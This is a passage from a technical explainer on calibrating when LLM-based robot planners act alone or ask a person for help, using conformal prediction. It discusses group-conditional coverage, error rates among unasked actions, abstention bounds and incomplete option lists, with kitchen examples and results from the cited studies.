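A group can easily be that small, as in Ren and colleagues' office kitchen. They drew instructions from seven equally likely types, one of which they call unsafe, for example a request to put "the bowl" on the stove. Each type made up 14.3% of the instructions, just under the ε of 15%. A robot that missed the correct option for every unsafe instruction and no others would have had 85.7% coverage, which meets the 85% target. Even with average coverage at the stricter 89.0%, coverage for unsafe instructions could be as low as about 23%. A capable model would probably do much better than these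 worst cases, but the guarantee does not rule them out.

Milder gaps occur in ordinary data. Vovk calibrated a spam filter on 999 messages with a 5% error target, tested it on 1,000 more, and repeated this for eight random splits. An error meant that the prediction set left out the correct label. The average error rate was 5.75% overall, but 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. Losing a real message does more damage than letting some spam through, so this gap was in the less harmful direction, though the method did not ensure that. The error rate also varied with the number of dollar signs in a message, from 6.70% for messages with few to 2.86% for messages with many.

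### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

The owner might even want 90% coverage for every exact scene and instruction. Vovk, adapting a lemma by Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution of cases. The result applies when no exact input has a positive probability of occurring, as with continuous sensor readings. At almost every input, a method with this guarantee would have to include each option, right or wrong, in its prediction set with probability at least 1−ε (here 90%).

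When the answer is a number, the prediction interval has to be infinitely long most of the time. The result is just as damaging when there are only a few options, even though a set can never hold more than all of them. With five options and ε = 0.1, the sets contain at least 4.5 options on average. The robot can act correctly without help only if its set leaves out every wrong option, and it may leave out any given option at most 10% of the time. So it acts correctly without help in at most one case in ten, however clear the instruction. A robot could also satisfy the guarantee by ignoring the scene and keeping all five options with probability 90% and none with probability 10%, but it would then ask for help every time.

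Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. It can be illustrated with a scene with both bowls on the counter, the instruction "put the bowl in the microwave", and an option that is almost certainly wrong, such as "open the microwave". A second, hypothetical world is identical except that once in a million cases this exact scene and instruction occur and the person only wants the door open. The exact input would otherwise never recur, so whenever it occurs in the second world, "open the microwave" is correct. The guarantee therefore requires the method to keep that option at least 90% of the time. But the added case has at most a 0.04% chance of appearing among 400 calibration scenarios, so the method almost always has the same data in both worlds. It must therefore keep the option at least 89.96% of the time in the first world too. Making the added case ever rarer brings this up to 90%,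 and the same argument works for any option in any scene.

A planner's prompt is text, so each exact prompt has some positive probability, but this helps only if the prompt recurs. Vovk observes that an input that appears many times in the calibration data can have its own threshold, based on those appearances alone. This might work for a robot that hears the same ten commands in the same bare room. In a family kitchen, where the prompt lists whatever is on the counter that day, most prompts will be new, and the argument still applies almost unchanged.

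The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for any data distribution, so coverage in a particular kitchen need not be uneven. A builder willing to make an assumption about the data can guarantee more, but then has to defend that assumption. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), which restates the impossibility result, cites a method by Zhang and Candès that assumes the scores come from a mixture of distributions, and notes that the resulting guarantee is approximate.

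One compromise is to guarantee coverage for every group above a certain size, rather than for every single input, without specifying the groups. A crude way to guarantee a miss rate of at most ε in every group with a share of at least δ is to calibrate for a miss rate of at most εδ over all cases. Even if every miss falls in one such group, its own miss rate is then no more than ε. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of requests, overall coverage has to be 99.5%. For groups of one in a hundred it has to be 99.95%, and the robot needs 1,999 calibration scenarios before it can ever act alone. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) proved, for numerical predictions, that no method valid for every distribution can do essentially better than this crude one, so a builder who wants smaller sets has to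 specify the groups.

### Calibrating each group separately

If the groups don't overlap, the builder can simply apply the usual recipe to each group's calibration scenarios, which gives each group its own threshold. Exchangeable cases remain exchangeable within a group, so the counting argument still works there and every group has coverage of at least 1−ε. Any mixture of the groups then has at least that coverage too, so the guarantee still holds if hazardous requests become more or less common.

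In the example with 1,000 requests, suppose the builder brings both groups to exactly 95% coverage. Misses among hazardous requests fall from 41 to 5, while misses among ordinary ones rise from 9 to 45. The total is still 50, but the robot asks for help more often with hazardous requests and probably less often with ordinary ones. If the builder instead set targets of 99% for hazardous requests and 95% for ordinary ones, the robot would miss one hazardous request and 45 ordinary ones.

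When Vovk calibrated the spam filter separately for email and spam, the error rates were 5.10% and 5.15%, respectively. The filter kept both labels for 1.15% of messages, up from 0.41%.

Vovk's groups depend on the correct label, but the filter can use them without having that label because it compares each candidate label with the threshold for that candidate's own group. A robot could likewise compare "put the metal bowl in the microwave" with the threshold for actions that involve heat. Other groups depend on the scene, such as requests made while something on the counter must not go in the microwave, and then the robot has to recognise the group before it can choose a threshold. If it uses a detector for this, the guarantee applies to the requests that the detector flags, and a hazardous request that the detector misses gets the threshold for ordinary requests.

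The main drawback is the amount of data required. The table shows how many hazardous scenarios the builder needs before the robot can ever act alone on a hazardous request. It gives the number first for coverage averaged over calibration sets, then for coverage that holds in 99% of calibration sets, as in KnowNo. The last column assumes that one request in 100 is hazardous and that the builder collects requests as they come.

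| Target for hazardous requests | Hazardous scenarios, on average over calibration sets | Hazardous scenarios, for 99% of calibration sets | Requests to collect for the 99% version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 44 | About 4,400 |
| 95% | 19 | 90 | About 9,000 |
| 99% | 99 | 459 | About 45,900 |

The third column uses the Beta result to give the smallest group for which coverage has at most a 1% chance of falling short of the target. With so little data, the threshold is the group's highest score, and the chance of falling short is (1−ε)ⁿ. At the rate Ren and colleagues worked, labelling 9,000 single-decision scenarios would take about 34 hours. Even with the minimum amount of data, the robot may still ask about almost everything, because a threshold at the highest score keeps every option that is at least as likely as the least likely correct answer in the group. Vovk advises against categories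 with fewer than about 100 cases.

A builder who stops at 400 requests will have about four hazardous ones. With so few, the robot asks about every hazardous request. The owner may want this if the hazard is serious, and it adds few questions because such requests are rare.

The builder can also stage hazardous scenarios instead of waiting for them. Separate calibration allows this because the group's frequency in the calibration set doesn't matter. Labelling 90 staged scenarios would take about 20 minutes. But the staged scenarios have to be exchangeable with the hazardous requests that real people make. If the metal bowl is always in plain view in the staged scenes but half-hidden behind the toaster in real ones, the threshold may be too strict or too lax, and the builder can no longer tell which from the guarantee.

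### Groups that overlap

Groups can overlap, as when a request involves heat and also comes from a child. The builder could calibrate each combination of properties separately, but ten yes-or-no properties make 1,024 combinations, most with hardly any scenarios. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès developed a method that handles overlapping groups directly in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (2023).

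Their method sets the threshold for each case by adding up one number for each group the case belongs to. Suppose the number is 0.55 for all requests, 0.30 for requests that involve heat and 0.10 for requests from children. An ordinary request then has a threshold of 0.55, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.45. A child's request that involves heat has a threshold of 0.95, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.05.

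The method finds these numbers by quantile regression, which penalises each gap between a scenario's score s and its threshold t:

penalty = (1−ε)(s − t) if the score is above the threshold, and ε(t − s) if it is below.

With ε = 0.1, a threshold that is too low is penalized nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. If all cases share a single threshold, the best choice is the 90th percentile of the scores, so ordinary conformal calibration is the simplest version of the method. As before, the new case must count as one of the n+1 cases. Its correct option is unknown, so the method treats each option in turn as correct, adds its score to the calibration scores, refits the thresholds, and keeps the option if its score is no higher than the threshold for the new case.

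Gibbs and colleagues prove that every named group then has coverage of at least 1−ε, however the groups overlap. If there are m groups and the scores vary continuously, coverage in a group with share π exceeds the target by at most m/((n+1)π). With 400 scenarios and five groups, this limit is 2.5 percentage points for a group that makes up half of all cases and 12.5 points for one that makes up a tenth. For a group that makes up one case in a hundred, the formula gives more than 100 points, so it sets no limit, and the robot may keep every option. With this method, a shortage of data on rare hazards therefore leads to extra questions about them.

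The same theorem covers some changes in the mix of requests. If requests that involve heat become three times as common in winter, coverage over the new mix is still at least 1−ε if the builder named both "all requests" and "requests that involve heat" as groups. The guarantee also requires that what people mean by a given request stays the same.

### Groups that nobody named

Suppose someone asks the robot to put an aerosol can down next to a lit stove. If the builder never thought of aerosols, such requests fall into a broader group, such as "ordinary" or "involves heat", and the guarantee applies only to that group's average. The floor of 1 − ε/π applies again within the group, so with a 95% target, a kind of request that makes up 5% or less of its group could have zero coverage.

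Gibbs and colleagues found something similar when they predicted violent crime rates in American communities, using 650 communities for calibration and a 90% target. They required exact coverage when the data were reweighted by racial make-up, but treated age and income only approximately. Ordinary split conformal prediction met the target overall but not under the racial reweightings, while their method met it under all of them. But by the method's own estimates, coverage was too low in communities with older populations and too high in those with high median incomes. Coverage also improved in the communities where a racial group's share was highest, although the method did not explicitly target them. Naming a few broad groups may therefore improve coverage for closely related groups, but without a guarantee.

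The builder can look for neglected groups by finding clusters of misses in labelled data, but then needs separate data for calibration, because the proof requires groups that do not depend on the calibration scores. This requirement also rules out "cases in which the robot acts alone" as a group, because those cases depend on the threshold, which is computed from the calibration scores.

Naming every possible group does not work either. Barber and colleagues show that if a family of groups can pick out every subset of almost any 2n+2 inputs, then a method that assumes only exchangeability needs prediction sets as large to protect that family as to protect all groups of the same minimum size. A search for groups can also find only those that appear in the data. If aerosols come up once in 10,000 requests on average, a set of 400 scenarios has a 96% chance of containing none.

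## How often the robot is wrong when it acts without asking

When the prediction set contains only one option, the robot acts without asking, and a wrong choice can put the metal bowl in the microwave. The owner has most reason to worry about these tasks, because in the others a person sees the options and can stop a bad one. Coverage is an average over all tasks, so it can be high even if the robot is often wrong when it acts alone. The same is true for any other group of cases.

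A robot with 85% coverage might ask for help in 80 tasks out of 100 and act alone in the other 20. Its prediction sets may omit the correct option in 15 of the 100 tasks. If all 15 are tasks where it acts alone, the robot is wrong three times out of four when it acts without asking, even though the coverage guarantee still holds.

### The bound that coverage implies

Coverage does put some limit on these errors, by the same reasoning as for any group of cases. At most a share ε of all tasks are misses, and a robot with a help rate of h acts alone in a share 1−h of tasks. So

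P(wrong, given that the robot acts alone) = P(acts alone and is wrong) / P(acts alone) ≤ ε/(1−h).

The ceiling rises with the help rate h and reaches 100% when h is 1−ε. The table applies the formula to experiments in which Ren and colleagues set ε at 15%.

| Experiment | Help rate | Ceiling on errors when acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks and bowls, unusual names for objects | 18% | 18% |
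| Robot in an office kitchen | 67% | 45% |
| Simulated blocks and bowls, vague directions | 69% | 48% |
| Simulated blocks and bowls, vague numbers | 79% | 71% |
| Two-armed robot, every instruction ambiguous | 92% | None |

For tasks with several decisions, the same formula applies to whole episodes that finish without a question. When the robot arm sorted toy food, ε was 25% and the arm asked at least once in 92% of episodes. Coverage therefore doesn't limit the error rate in the remaining 8%, since all of those episodes could go wrong and still make up less than 25% of the total.

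At most 15 tasks in 100 end with a wrong action that nobody approved. That may be enough information for someone deciding whether to buy the robot. But someone who sees it reach for a bowl without asking wants to know how likely that action is to be wrong, and the coverage guarantee gives only an upper limit on that probability.

The error rate can be close to the ceiling because misses tend to occur in singletons, since a set with several options has more chances to include the correct one. Even a planner whose confidences are true probabilities can reach the ceiling. In the earlier example with equal numbers of vague and clear instructions, such a planner asked about every vague one, so all its misses (2.5% of tasks) occurred when it acted alone. Its error rate when acting alone was therefore 5%, exactly ε/(1−h) with ε = 2.5% and h = 50%.

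A builder could try to choose ε based on the error rate the owner will accept. If the kitchen robot asks for help 67% of the time, ε would have to be about 1.7% to guarantee that at most 5% of the actions it takes without asking are wrong. But a smaller ε makes the robot ask more often, which raises h and requires a still smaller ε. With a weak model, this cycle may end only when the robot asks about everything.

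### Errors among certain choices in a kitchen benchmark

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) measured how often planners are wrong when they are certain. Their main results use GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, so the figures describe an older generation of models. They added more hazards to the kitchen scenarios from the KnowNo study, such as a plastic tray that might go in the oven or an iPad that someone wants to dry in the microwave. They used 400 scenarios for calibration and 200 for testing.

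The success rate in their study is the share of scenarios in which the prediction set contains what the person wanted, so it measures coverage. The help rate is the share in which the set has more than one option. They added several metrics, of which three matter most here:

- The overask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks in which the planner is uncertain.
- The overstep rate is the share of wrong choices among those about which the planner is certain.
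- The unsafe rate is the share of all scenarios in which the planner is certain of an unsafe action.

The paper's own method, introspective planning, adds a step of written reasoning. Before deployment, the model receives 400 tasks with the valid options marked and writes out why they are valid. For a new task, the program adds the three most similar examples to the prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning before it chooses. The planner can then list the valid options directly or use conformal calibration to pick them. The baselines in the last row of the table also list options directly, with various prompts.

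| Method | Success | Help | Overask | Overstep | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, calibrated for 85% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 1.0% |
| Introspective planning, calibrated for 85% | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 1.5% |
| Introspective planning, uncalibrated | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| Four uncalibrated baselines | 82.5–88.0% | 62.5–67.0% | 1.3–10.3% | 26.1–37.3% | 2.5–4.0% |

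KnowNo met its target to within sampling error, yet 35.3% of the choices it was certain enough to make without asking were wrong. It also asked for help in about half of the tasks where it didn't need to. These unnecessary questions raise the ceiling on the error rate when the robot acts alone, because they remove easy tasks from that group but leave the confident mistakes in it.

The ceiling for KnowNo here is 0.15/0.225, or about 67%, so the measured rate is roughly half of what the guarantee allows. The ceiling holds even though the help rate leaves out empty sets, because every empty set is itself a miss and uses up some of the ε that wrong singletons could otherwise account for. The measured rate is imprecise because KnowNo asked for help in all but 45 of the 200 test scenarios. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

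With the older GPT-3.5, overstep rates were closer to the ceiling. On the original kitchen scenarios, KnowNo asked for help 74.5% of the time, which puts the ceiling at 58.8%, and its overstep rate was also 58.8%. Calibrated introspective planning had an overstep rate of 36.6% against a ceiling of 37.0%. On the scenarios with added hazards, KnowNo asked 94% of the time, and the formula gives no ceiling.

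The written reasoning helped the calibrated planner, which asked less often than KnowNo and was wrong less often when it didn't ask. But the same method did much better without calibration. Part of the gap comes from the 85% target. Calibration sets the cut-off to match the target, so if the model could exceed it, the cut-off rises and the planner discards some correct options it would otherwise have kept. Liang and colleagues found that the calibrated planner overstepped less with stricter targets, but they still list the gap between the two versions as a limitation.

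The uncalibrated version doesn't let its owner set the error rate, and the 3.8% measured in testing isn't guaranteed. An owner who had only these numbers might still reasonably prefer it.

KnowNo's caution improved safety somewhat. It was certain of an unsafe action in 1.0% of scenarios, less than any of the four baselines, though the counts were only two scenarios for KnowNo and five to eight for the baselines. This rate is a share of all scenarios, including those in which the robot asks for help, so asking more often lowers it. Among only the scenarios in which KnowNo did not ask, the rate would be about 4%.

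The difference was larger in another test that used only safety-critical scenarios. The baselines asked for help in 29% to 43% of these, and their sets contained the intended action only 45% to 55% of the time. KnowNo asked for help in 78%, and its sets contained the intended action 83% of the time. But 64% of its sets also contained an unsafe option, which the person would have to reject.

### Being right without recognising the ambiguity

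A robot can also guess correctly when it should have asked. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a Sprite, a bag of kettle chips and a Coke are on the counter, and the robot is told to put the soda in the drawer. With two sodas and two drawers, the instruction has four readings, and the language model listed all four. KnowNo kept only the Coke in the top drawer and acted without asking. The person happened to mean that, so the scenario counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers. A baseline that adds up confidences kept three options and would have asked.

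If people mean each of the four readings equally often, a robot that always puts the Coke in the top drawer is right a quarter of the time. Calibration counts the other cases as misses. If such requests are common, the misses lower the cut-off until the set includes more readings, but if they are rare, the misses fit within the allowed error rate ε and the robot can keep guessing. In a household that keeps its drinks in the middle drawer, a robot with the same bias would be wrong every time, and its record of past successes would not warn the owner.

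Telling a lucky guess from a justified choice requires labels for every valid reading of the instruction, not only the one the person had in mind. Liang and colleagues labeled every valid reading, and their overstep rate, which they describe as covering choices that are "over-confident or incorrect", seems to count some lucky guesses as errors. On the original kitchen scenarios with GPT-4 Turbo, a baseline called Auto-CoT had a success rate of 97% and a help rate of 72%. It therefore missed the person's intent in 3% of scenarios and acted without asking in 28%. Even if every miss fell within that 28%, at most 11% of the choices it made without asking would have been wrong. Its reported overstep rate was 19.3%, so some of the choices counted as oversteps must have matched what the person wanted.

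The 35.3% for KnowNo may therefore include lucky guesses like the soda, so the share of its certain choices that went against the person's wishes may be somewhat lower. A lucky guess shouldn't count as an error when measuring the damage done so far, but it probably should when deciding whether to trust the robot with the next vague instruction.

A robot can ask for help without understanding the ambiguity. If told to bring the soda, it might ask whether the person wants the Coke, the Sprite or the apple. Liang and colleagues therefore also counted how often the robot's set matched the valid options exactly. It did so in 37.5% of scenarios with KnowNo, 58% with calibrated introspective planning and 93% with the uncalibrated version.

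### Why recalibrating on the singletons is circular

The obvious remedy is to calibrate again using only the calibration scenarios that produced singletons. Suppose a builder has 400 scenarios and the first cut-off produces 90 singletons, 30 of them wrong. For 90% coverage among the 90, the usual formula gives k = ⌈91 × 0.9⌉ = 82, so the new, lower cut-off keeps the correct option in 82 of the 90 scenarios, and the misses fall from 30 to 8.

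But the lower cut-off also adds other options to the sets. Suppose 50 of the 90 sets now have two or more options, so the robot asks about those and acts alone in the other 40 cases. In the eight scenarios where the set still omits the correct option, the model gave that option almost no confidence. If it gave nearly all of its confidence to one wrong option, these sets are still singletons, and the robot is wrong in 8 of the 40 cases, or 20%, although the builder aimed for 10%. A third round would calibrate on those 40, but each new round lowers the cut-off again and leaves fewer singletons, so the robot acts alone on a different group of cases from the one used for calibration.

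The proof of coverage also fails, because which cases are singletons depends on the calibration scores. Singletons were ruled out as a group earlier for the same reason. Only the calibration scenarios helped set the first cut-off, so once that cut-off is used to select singletons, the calibration scenarios and the new scenario are no longer exchangeable.

### Coverage after a selection fixed in advance

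The builder can avoid this circularity by fixing the selection rule in advance, using a separate batch of scenarios to set the first threshold. "Has exactly one option above 0.18" is then a property of the scene and the instruction, like "involves heat". The builder can group the cases with this property and use the remaining calibration scenarios in that group to set a second threshold. The second threshold doesn't change which cases are in the group, so the usual counting argument applies.

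Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, show how to do this without a separate batch. (This is Zhimei Ren, not the first author of the KnowNo study.) They list KnowNo among the methods that in effect treat a small prediction set as a sign of confidence, and their target is selection-conditional coverage:

P(correct option in the set, given that the rule selected this case) ≥ 1−α.

Here α is the allowed miss rate among selected cases. Prediction sets with ordinary coverage can miss much more often among those cases. In one cited drug-discovery dataset, the nominal miss rate was 1%, but more than 30% of the sets containing only "active" were wrong.

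Their method swaps the new scenario with each calibration scenario in turn. After each swap, the program recomputes the first cut-off and checks whether the calibration scenario would have been selected in the new one's place. The calibration scenarios that pass form a reference set, and the program computes the second cut-off from their scores in the usual way. The correct option in the new scenario is unknown but would affect the first cut-off after a swap, so the program has to repeat the swaps with each option treated as correct. With 400 calibration scenarios and five options, that makes 2,000 swaps.

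The proof resembles the original one. Among the n+1 scenarios, considered without regard to order, some would be selected if they were in the new position. If the scenario actually in that position is selected, then by exchangeability it is equally likely to be any of these, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among theirs. The argument works for any selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration data, including "the first prediction set is a singleton".

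Jin and Ren tested a similar rule on hospital records by predicting how long patients would stay in intensive care and selecting those whose prediction interval spanned five days or less. Ordinary conformal intervals missed the true length of stay too often for these patients, and their method reached the target coverage by widening the intervals. In their drug-discovery tests, ordinary prediction sets covered some selected groups too rarely and others more often than necessary. Which groups were covered too rarely depended on the nonconformity score.

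For a robot, the drawback is that the second set may contain several options. The guarantee covers all cases that looked clear at first, including those in which the second set leads the robot to ask for help. If the robot acts alone only when the second set is also a singleton, the ceiling on its error rate when acting alone is α divided by the share of covered cases in which it does so. With α = 5% and a share of 80%, the ceiling is 0.05/0.8, or 6.25%. This is much lower than 67% but still above 5%, and it depends on a share that the builder doesn't control.

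### Bounding the error among accepted answers

A more direct approach leaves the robot's choice alone and calibrates only the decision to act on it. The planner always proposes its favourite option together with an uncertainty score. It acts if the score is at or below a threshold t and otherwise asks. The quantity to control is then

R(t) = P(the proposed option is wrong, given that its uncertainty is at most t).

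*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) bounds the error rate among accepted answers in question answering. For a fixed threshold t, the method counts how many calibration answers are accepted and how many of those are wrong. If the cases are independent draws, the number of wrong answers among n accepted ones follows a binomial distribution with error rate R(t). A standard confidence bound (Clopper–Pearson) then gives an upper limit that R(t) exceeds with at most a small chosen probability δ. The method picks the largest threshold whose upper limit is no higher than the permitted error rate. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable, and a robot would have to ask every time.

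Suppose that, at a given threshold, the robot acts without asking in 100 of a builder's 400 scenarios and chooses wrongly in four of them. The observed error rate is 4%, and with δ = 5% the upper bound is about 8.9%, so the threshold meets a 10% limit. The threshold affects only which proposals the robot acts on, so this isn't circular.

However, the builder will want to compare several thresholds, and the more they test, the more likely one is to pass by luck. The theorem therefore requires the builder to fix a list of K thresholds in advance and test each at δ/K. With 20 thresholds, the bound for four errors in 100 rises from 8.9% to about 12.9%, so the same threshold no longer meets the 10% limit.

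Dong and Shinnou skip this correction in their implementation. They argue that testing thresholds in a fixed order at the full δ is enough because the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold. But fixed-order testing has to stop at the first failure. Their theorem does not cover their printed algorithm, which checks every observed score and keeps the largest one that passes.

In practice, the method mostly stayed within its error limits. The tests used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and each test was repeated on 100 random splits of the data. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, Qwen2.5-14B was wrong 16.8% of the time when it answered every question. With a 5% error limit, it answered 66% of the questions and was wrong on 4.4% of those.

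Weaker models often could not meet the same limit. For Vicuna-13B, with a base error rate of 34.7%, the method found no threshold in 86 of the 100 splits. In the other 14, the error rate averaged 5.5%, slightly above the limit. Selection may contribute here too, since a weak model tends to pass a strict test on splits where the calibration data happen to make it look more accurate than it is. The theorem limits how often the method returns a bad threshold across all possible calibration sets, so bad thresholds can be more common than that among the sets where it does return one.

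Strict targets are even harder to meet without the confidence bound. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) chose the largest threshold at which the observed error rate met the target, with no margin. Their uncertainty scores included semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, thresholds on entropy-based scores gave error rates well above the strictest targets.

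They trace this to confidently wrong answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, its semantic entropy is zero, the same as for a correct answer it knows well, so no entropy threshold can separate the two. If 15% of the answers with zero entropy are wrong, a rule based on entropy must either tolerate an error rate of around 15% or accept no answers. A planner with a strong bias towards top drawers could fail in the same way, by choosing the top drawer in every sample.

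Phillips and colleagues got closer to strict targets by adding a second signal, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is correct. They tested only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may fail differently. Adding a confidence bound would make the method more likely to report that a strict target is out of reach instead of missing it without warning, but it would not remove confident errors.

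An abstention rule determines when the robot asks but not which options it offers, so a builder may want to combine the rule with a conformal prediction set. The robot acts on its favourite option when the rule allows it, and otherwise shows the person the set. Let β be the permitted error rate among actions taken without asking, and h the share of tasks in which the robot asks. The robot then fails by acting wrongly on its own in at most a share β(1−h) of tasks, and by showing a set that lacks the correct option in at most a share ε. Suppose β is 5%, ε is 10% and the robot acts alone in 60% of tasks. If the calibration data were not misleading and people answer correctly, the robot completes at least 87% of tasks, and at most 5% of the actions it takes without asking are wrong.

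## Where the options come from and what counts as a correct one

The coverage guarantee concerns labels on a list of options that the language model wrote. If the right action isn't on the list, no threshold can put it in the prediction set. And if the labeller marks a bad action as correct, the robot can meet its coverage target while doing things its owner doesn't want.

The guarantee holds even if the option lists are poor, as long as the same process produces them during calibration and deployment. Ren and colleagues had the model write a list for each calibration scenario in the same way as for new ones. A new list is then as likely to be poor as a calibration list, so the scenarios stay exchangeable. A builder who calibrates on handwritten lists that always include the right action loses the guarantee.

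KnowNo lists only four actions, so even a capable model can be unable to include every plausible one. The list can hold all four readings of "put the soda in the drawer", but a third soda would bring the number to six. If people mean each of the six equally often, the right action is on the list at most two thirds of the time.

### The option that names no action

KnowNo includes a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", which is correct when none of the other four is. Every scenario therefore has a correct option, and the person names the missing action when the robot asks, so the completion theorem holds even when the other four choices are all wrong.

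KnowNo has the robot act without asking when the prediction set contains only one option. The robot can't follow this rule when that option is "an option not listed here", because it names no action to execute. The builder has to add an exception for this case, so that the robot either asks an open question, such as "What would you like me to do?", or stops.

Asking can't lower the completion rate. If the right action was missing from the list, the person names it. If it was on the list but fell below the cut-off, the task already counted as a failure under the theorem, and the person's answer may allow the robot to complete it. But naming an action takes more effort than picking one, and the robot has to be able to carry out whatever the person names. These cases should also count towards the help rate, even though the set has only one option.

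The robot could instead have the model write a second list. The original threshold would not be valid for that list, because the scenarios that need a second list are probably harder than average. To set a valid threshold, the builder would have to run the same two rounds of list-writing on the calibration scenarios.

The coverage theorem holds even for a model that always writes four useless options and then gives "an option not listed here" 99% confidence. Each prediction set contains only that option, which is always correct, so coverage is perfect but the person has to specify every action.

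### Why an incomplete list limits coverage

Without the fifth choice, a set can contain the right action only if the list did:

coverage = P(right action on the list) × P(it stays in the set, given that it is on the list).

Coverage can't exceed the share of scenarios in which the list of options includes the right action. Suppose that share is 88% and the builder wants 95% coverage. Among 400 calibration scenarios, 352 have a complete list and 48 don't. Those 48 have no correct option to score, so the builder has to give them an infinite nonconformity score. The threshold is the kth smallest score, where k = ⌈401 × 0.95⌉ = 381. Only 352 scores are finite, so the threshold is infinite. The robot then keeps every option and asks for help every time, but still covers only 88% of cases.

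Discarding the 48 scenarios with incomplete lists and calibrating on the other 352 gives k = ⌈353 × 0.95⌉ = 336 and a finite threshold. But the resulting coverage of 336/353, or about 95%, applies only when the list is complete. Lists are complete in 88% of scenarios, so coverage over all scenarios is 0.88 × 0.952, or about 84%.

Targets just below the ceiling also make the robot ask many questions. For 85% coverage overall, it has to keep the right action in 96.6% of the scenarios where that action is on the list, which requires a low cut-off. The ceiling falls as tasks get longer. If each list is complete 88% of the time, independently of the others, all the lists are complete in 68% of three-step tasks and 28% of ten-step tasks.

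The right action is on the list in only 88% of tasks. Adding "an option not listed here" makes it possible for the robot to complete 95%, but a person then has to name the right action in at least 7% of all tasks.

The same limit applies to open-ended answers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, point out that methods based on repeated sampling give valid coverage only if the target is below the share of calibration cases in which the correct answer appears among the samples. Their method needs no list of answers, because the model writes one answer and either gives it or declines. The method aims to set a lower limit on how often the given answers are correct. In tests on six datasets, an average of 75% of the given answers were correct.

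### Sampling until the list is probably complete

A builder who wants to keep prediction sets can raise the ceiling by letting the model write more options when it needs them. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrate a rule for when to stop:

1. The program samples an answer from the model.
2. It discards the answer if the model gave it too low a likelihood or if it is too similar to one already in the set. Otherwise it adds the answer to the set.
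3. It computes a confidence score for the whole set, such as the likelihood of the best answer in it. If the score is high enough, the program stops. Otherwise it samples again, up to a maximum of 20 times in their experiments.

The set should contain at least one acceptable answer. If each sample had an independent 50% chance of being acceptable, five samples would be enough to reach a 95% chance of including one, since all five would fail only 3% of the time. In practice the chance is unknown and varies from case to case, so the program has to learn from labelled data when to stop sampling.

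The rule has three thresholds (for similarity, likelihood and set confidence), so the method tests combinations of thresholds instead of sorting one list of scores. It runs each combination on calibration cases and counts the sets that contain no acceptable answer. A combination passes if so few misses would be unlikely at a true miss rate above ε. With 400 scenarios, ε = 5% and a 5% risk of wrongly passing a bad combination, up to 12 misses are allowed. To limit the risk that one of many combinations passes by luck, Quach and colleagues use part of the data to find and order promising combinations, then test them on the rest. Among those that pass, they choose one that gives small sets and wastes few samples.

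The experiments covered radiology reports, news summaries and trivia questions. The miss rate, averaged over 100 trials, never exceeded the target. On trivia questions, stopping rules that used the model's likelihoods gave sets that were, on average across targets, less than half the size of those from a rule that only counted samples.

Drawing more samples raises the limit on achievable coverage but doesn't remove it. If the right action appears within 20 samples in 98% of scenarios, only about eight in 400 are unavoidable misses, and a 95% target is within reach. If it appears in only 94%, about 24 are unavoidable misses, so no combination is likely to pass, and the method returns no setting if none does. This can easily happen if the model consistently misses some correct actions. For example, if it never proposes the middle drawer, drawing 100 samples instead of four won't help.

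### Estimating what the samples missed

In statistics, the missing mass is the probability that the right answer has not been sampled yet. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide when to stop sampling and when to allow for an answer outside the sample. Like KnowNo, the method has a fallback label, "everything else", for all unseen answers. A set that includes this label always counts as covering the right answer but gives little information about what that answer is, so the method is designed to use the label as rarely as possible.

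The estimate of the missing mass is the Good–Turing estimator, a classical formula that counts the answers seen exactly once:

estimated missing mass = (number of answers seen once) / (number of samples).

If many answers have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. Suppose a model proposes ten actions in response to the instruction "put the bowl in the microwave", and the program groups those with the same meaning. The plastic bowl appears six times, the metal bowl twice, a glass jug once and opening the microwave once. Two actions appeared only once, so the estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 20%.

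Noorani and colleagues derive a similar formula for deciding whether to take another sample. The estimated fall in the missing mass from one more sample is twice the number of answers seen exactly twice, divided by the square of the number of samples. Only the metal bowl appeared exactly twice in the ten samples, so the estimated fall is 2 × 1/10², or two percentage points. The program keeps sampling while the expected fall is large enough, and the builder sets that threshold to fit an average budget of samples per case.

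Calibration then works almost as before. A sampled answer has a nonconformity score of 1 minus its estimated probability, while "everything else" has a score of 2 minus the missing mass. Sampled answers therefore score at most 1 and "everything else" scores at least 1, so "everything else" joins the set only after all the sampled answers have.

In the example with 400 scenarios, the right action was sampled in 352, and those scenarios have scores of at most 1. The 381st smallest score is therefore the 29th smallest among the other 48. The threshold is now finite, and the set includes "everything else" only when the estimated missing mass is high. But the set now includes every sampled action, so the robot can act without asking only if all its samples agree.

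The estimate describes what the model would write next, which may differ from what the person wants. If a model proposes the top drawer ten times out of ten, no action has appeared only once, so the estimated missing mass is zero even if the person meant the middle drawer. Coverage still holds on average, because calibration uses labels of what people wanted. A calibration scenario like the drawer example gets the highest possible score, 2. If the model's samples all agree on a wrong action in 20 or more of the 400 calibration scenarios, the threshold rises to 2, every set includes "everything else", and the robot always asks.

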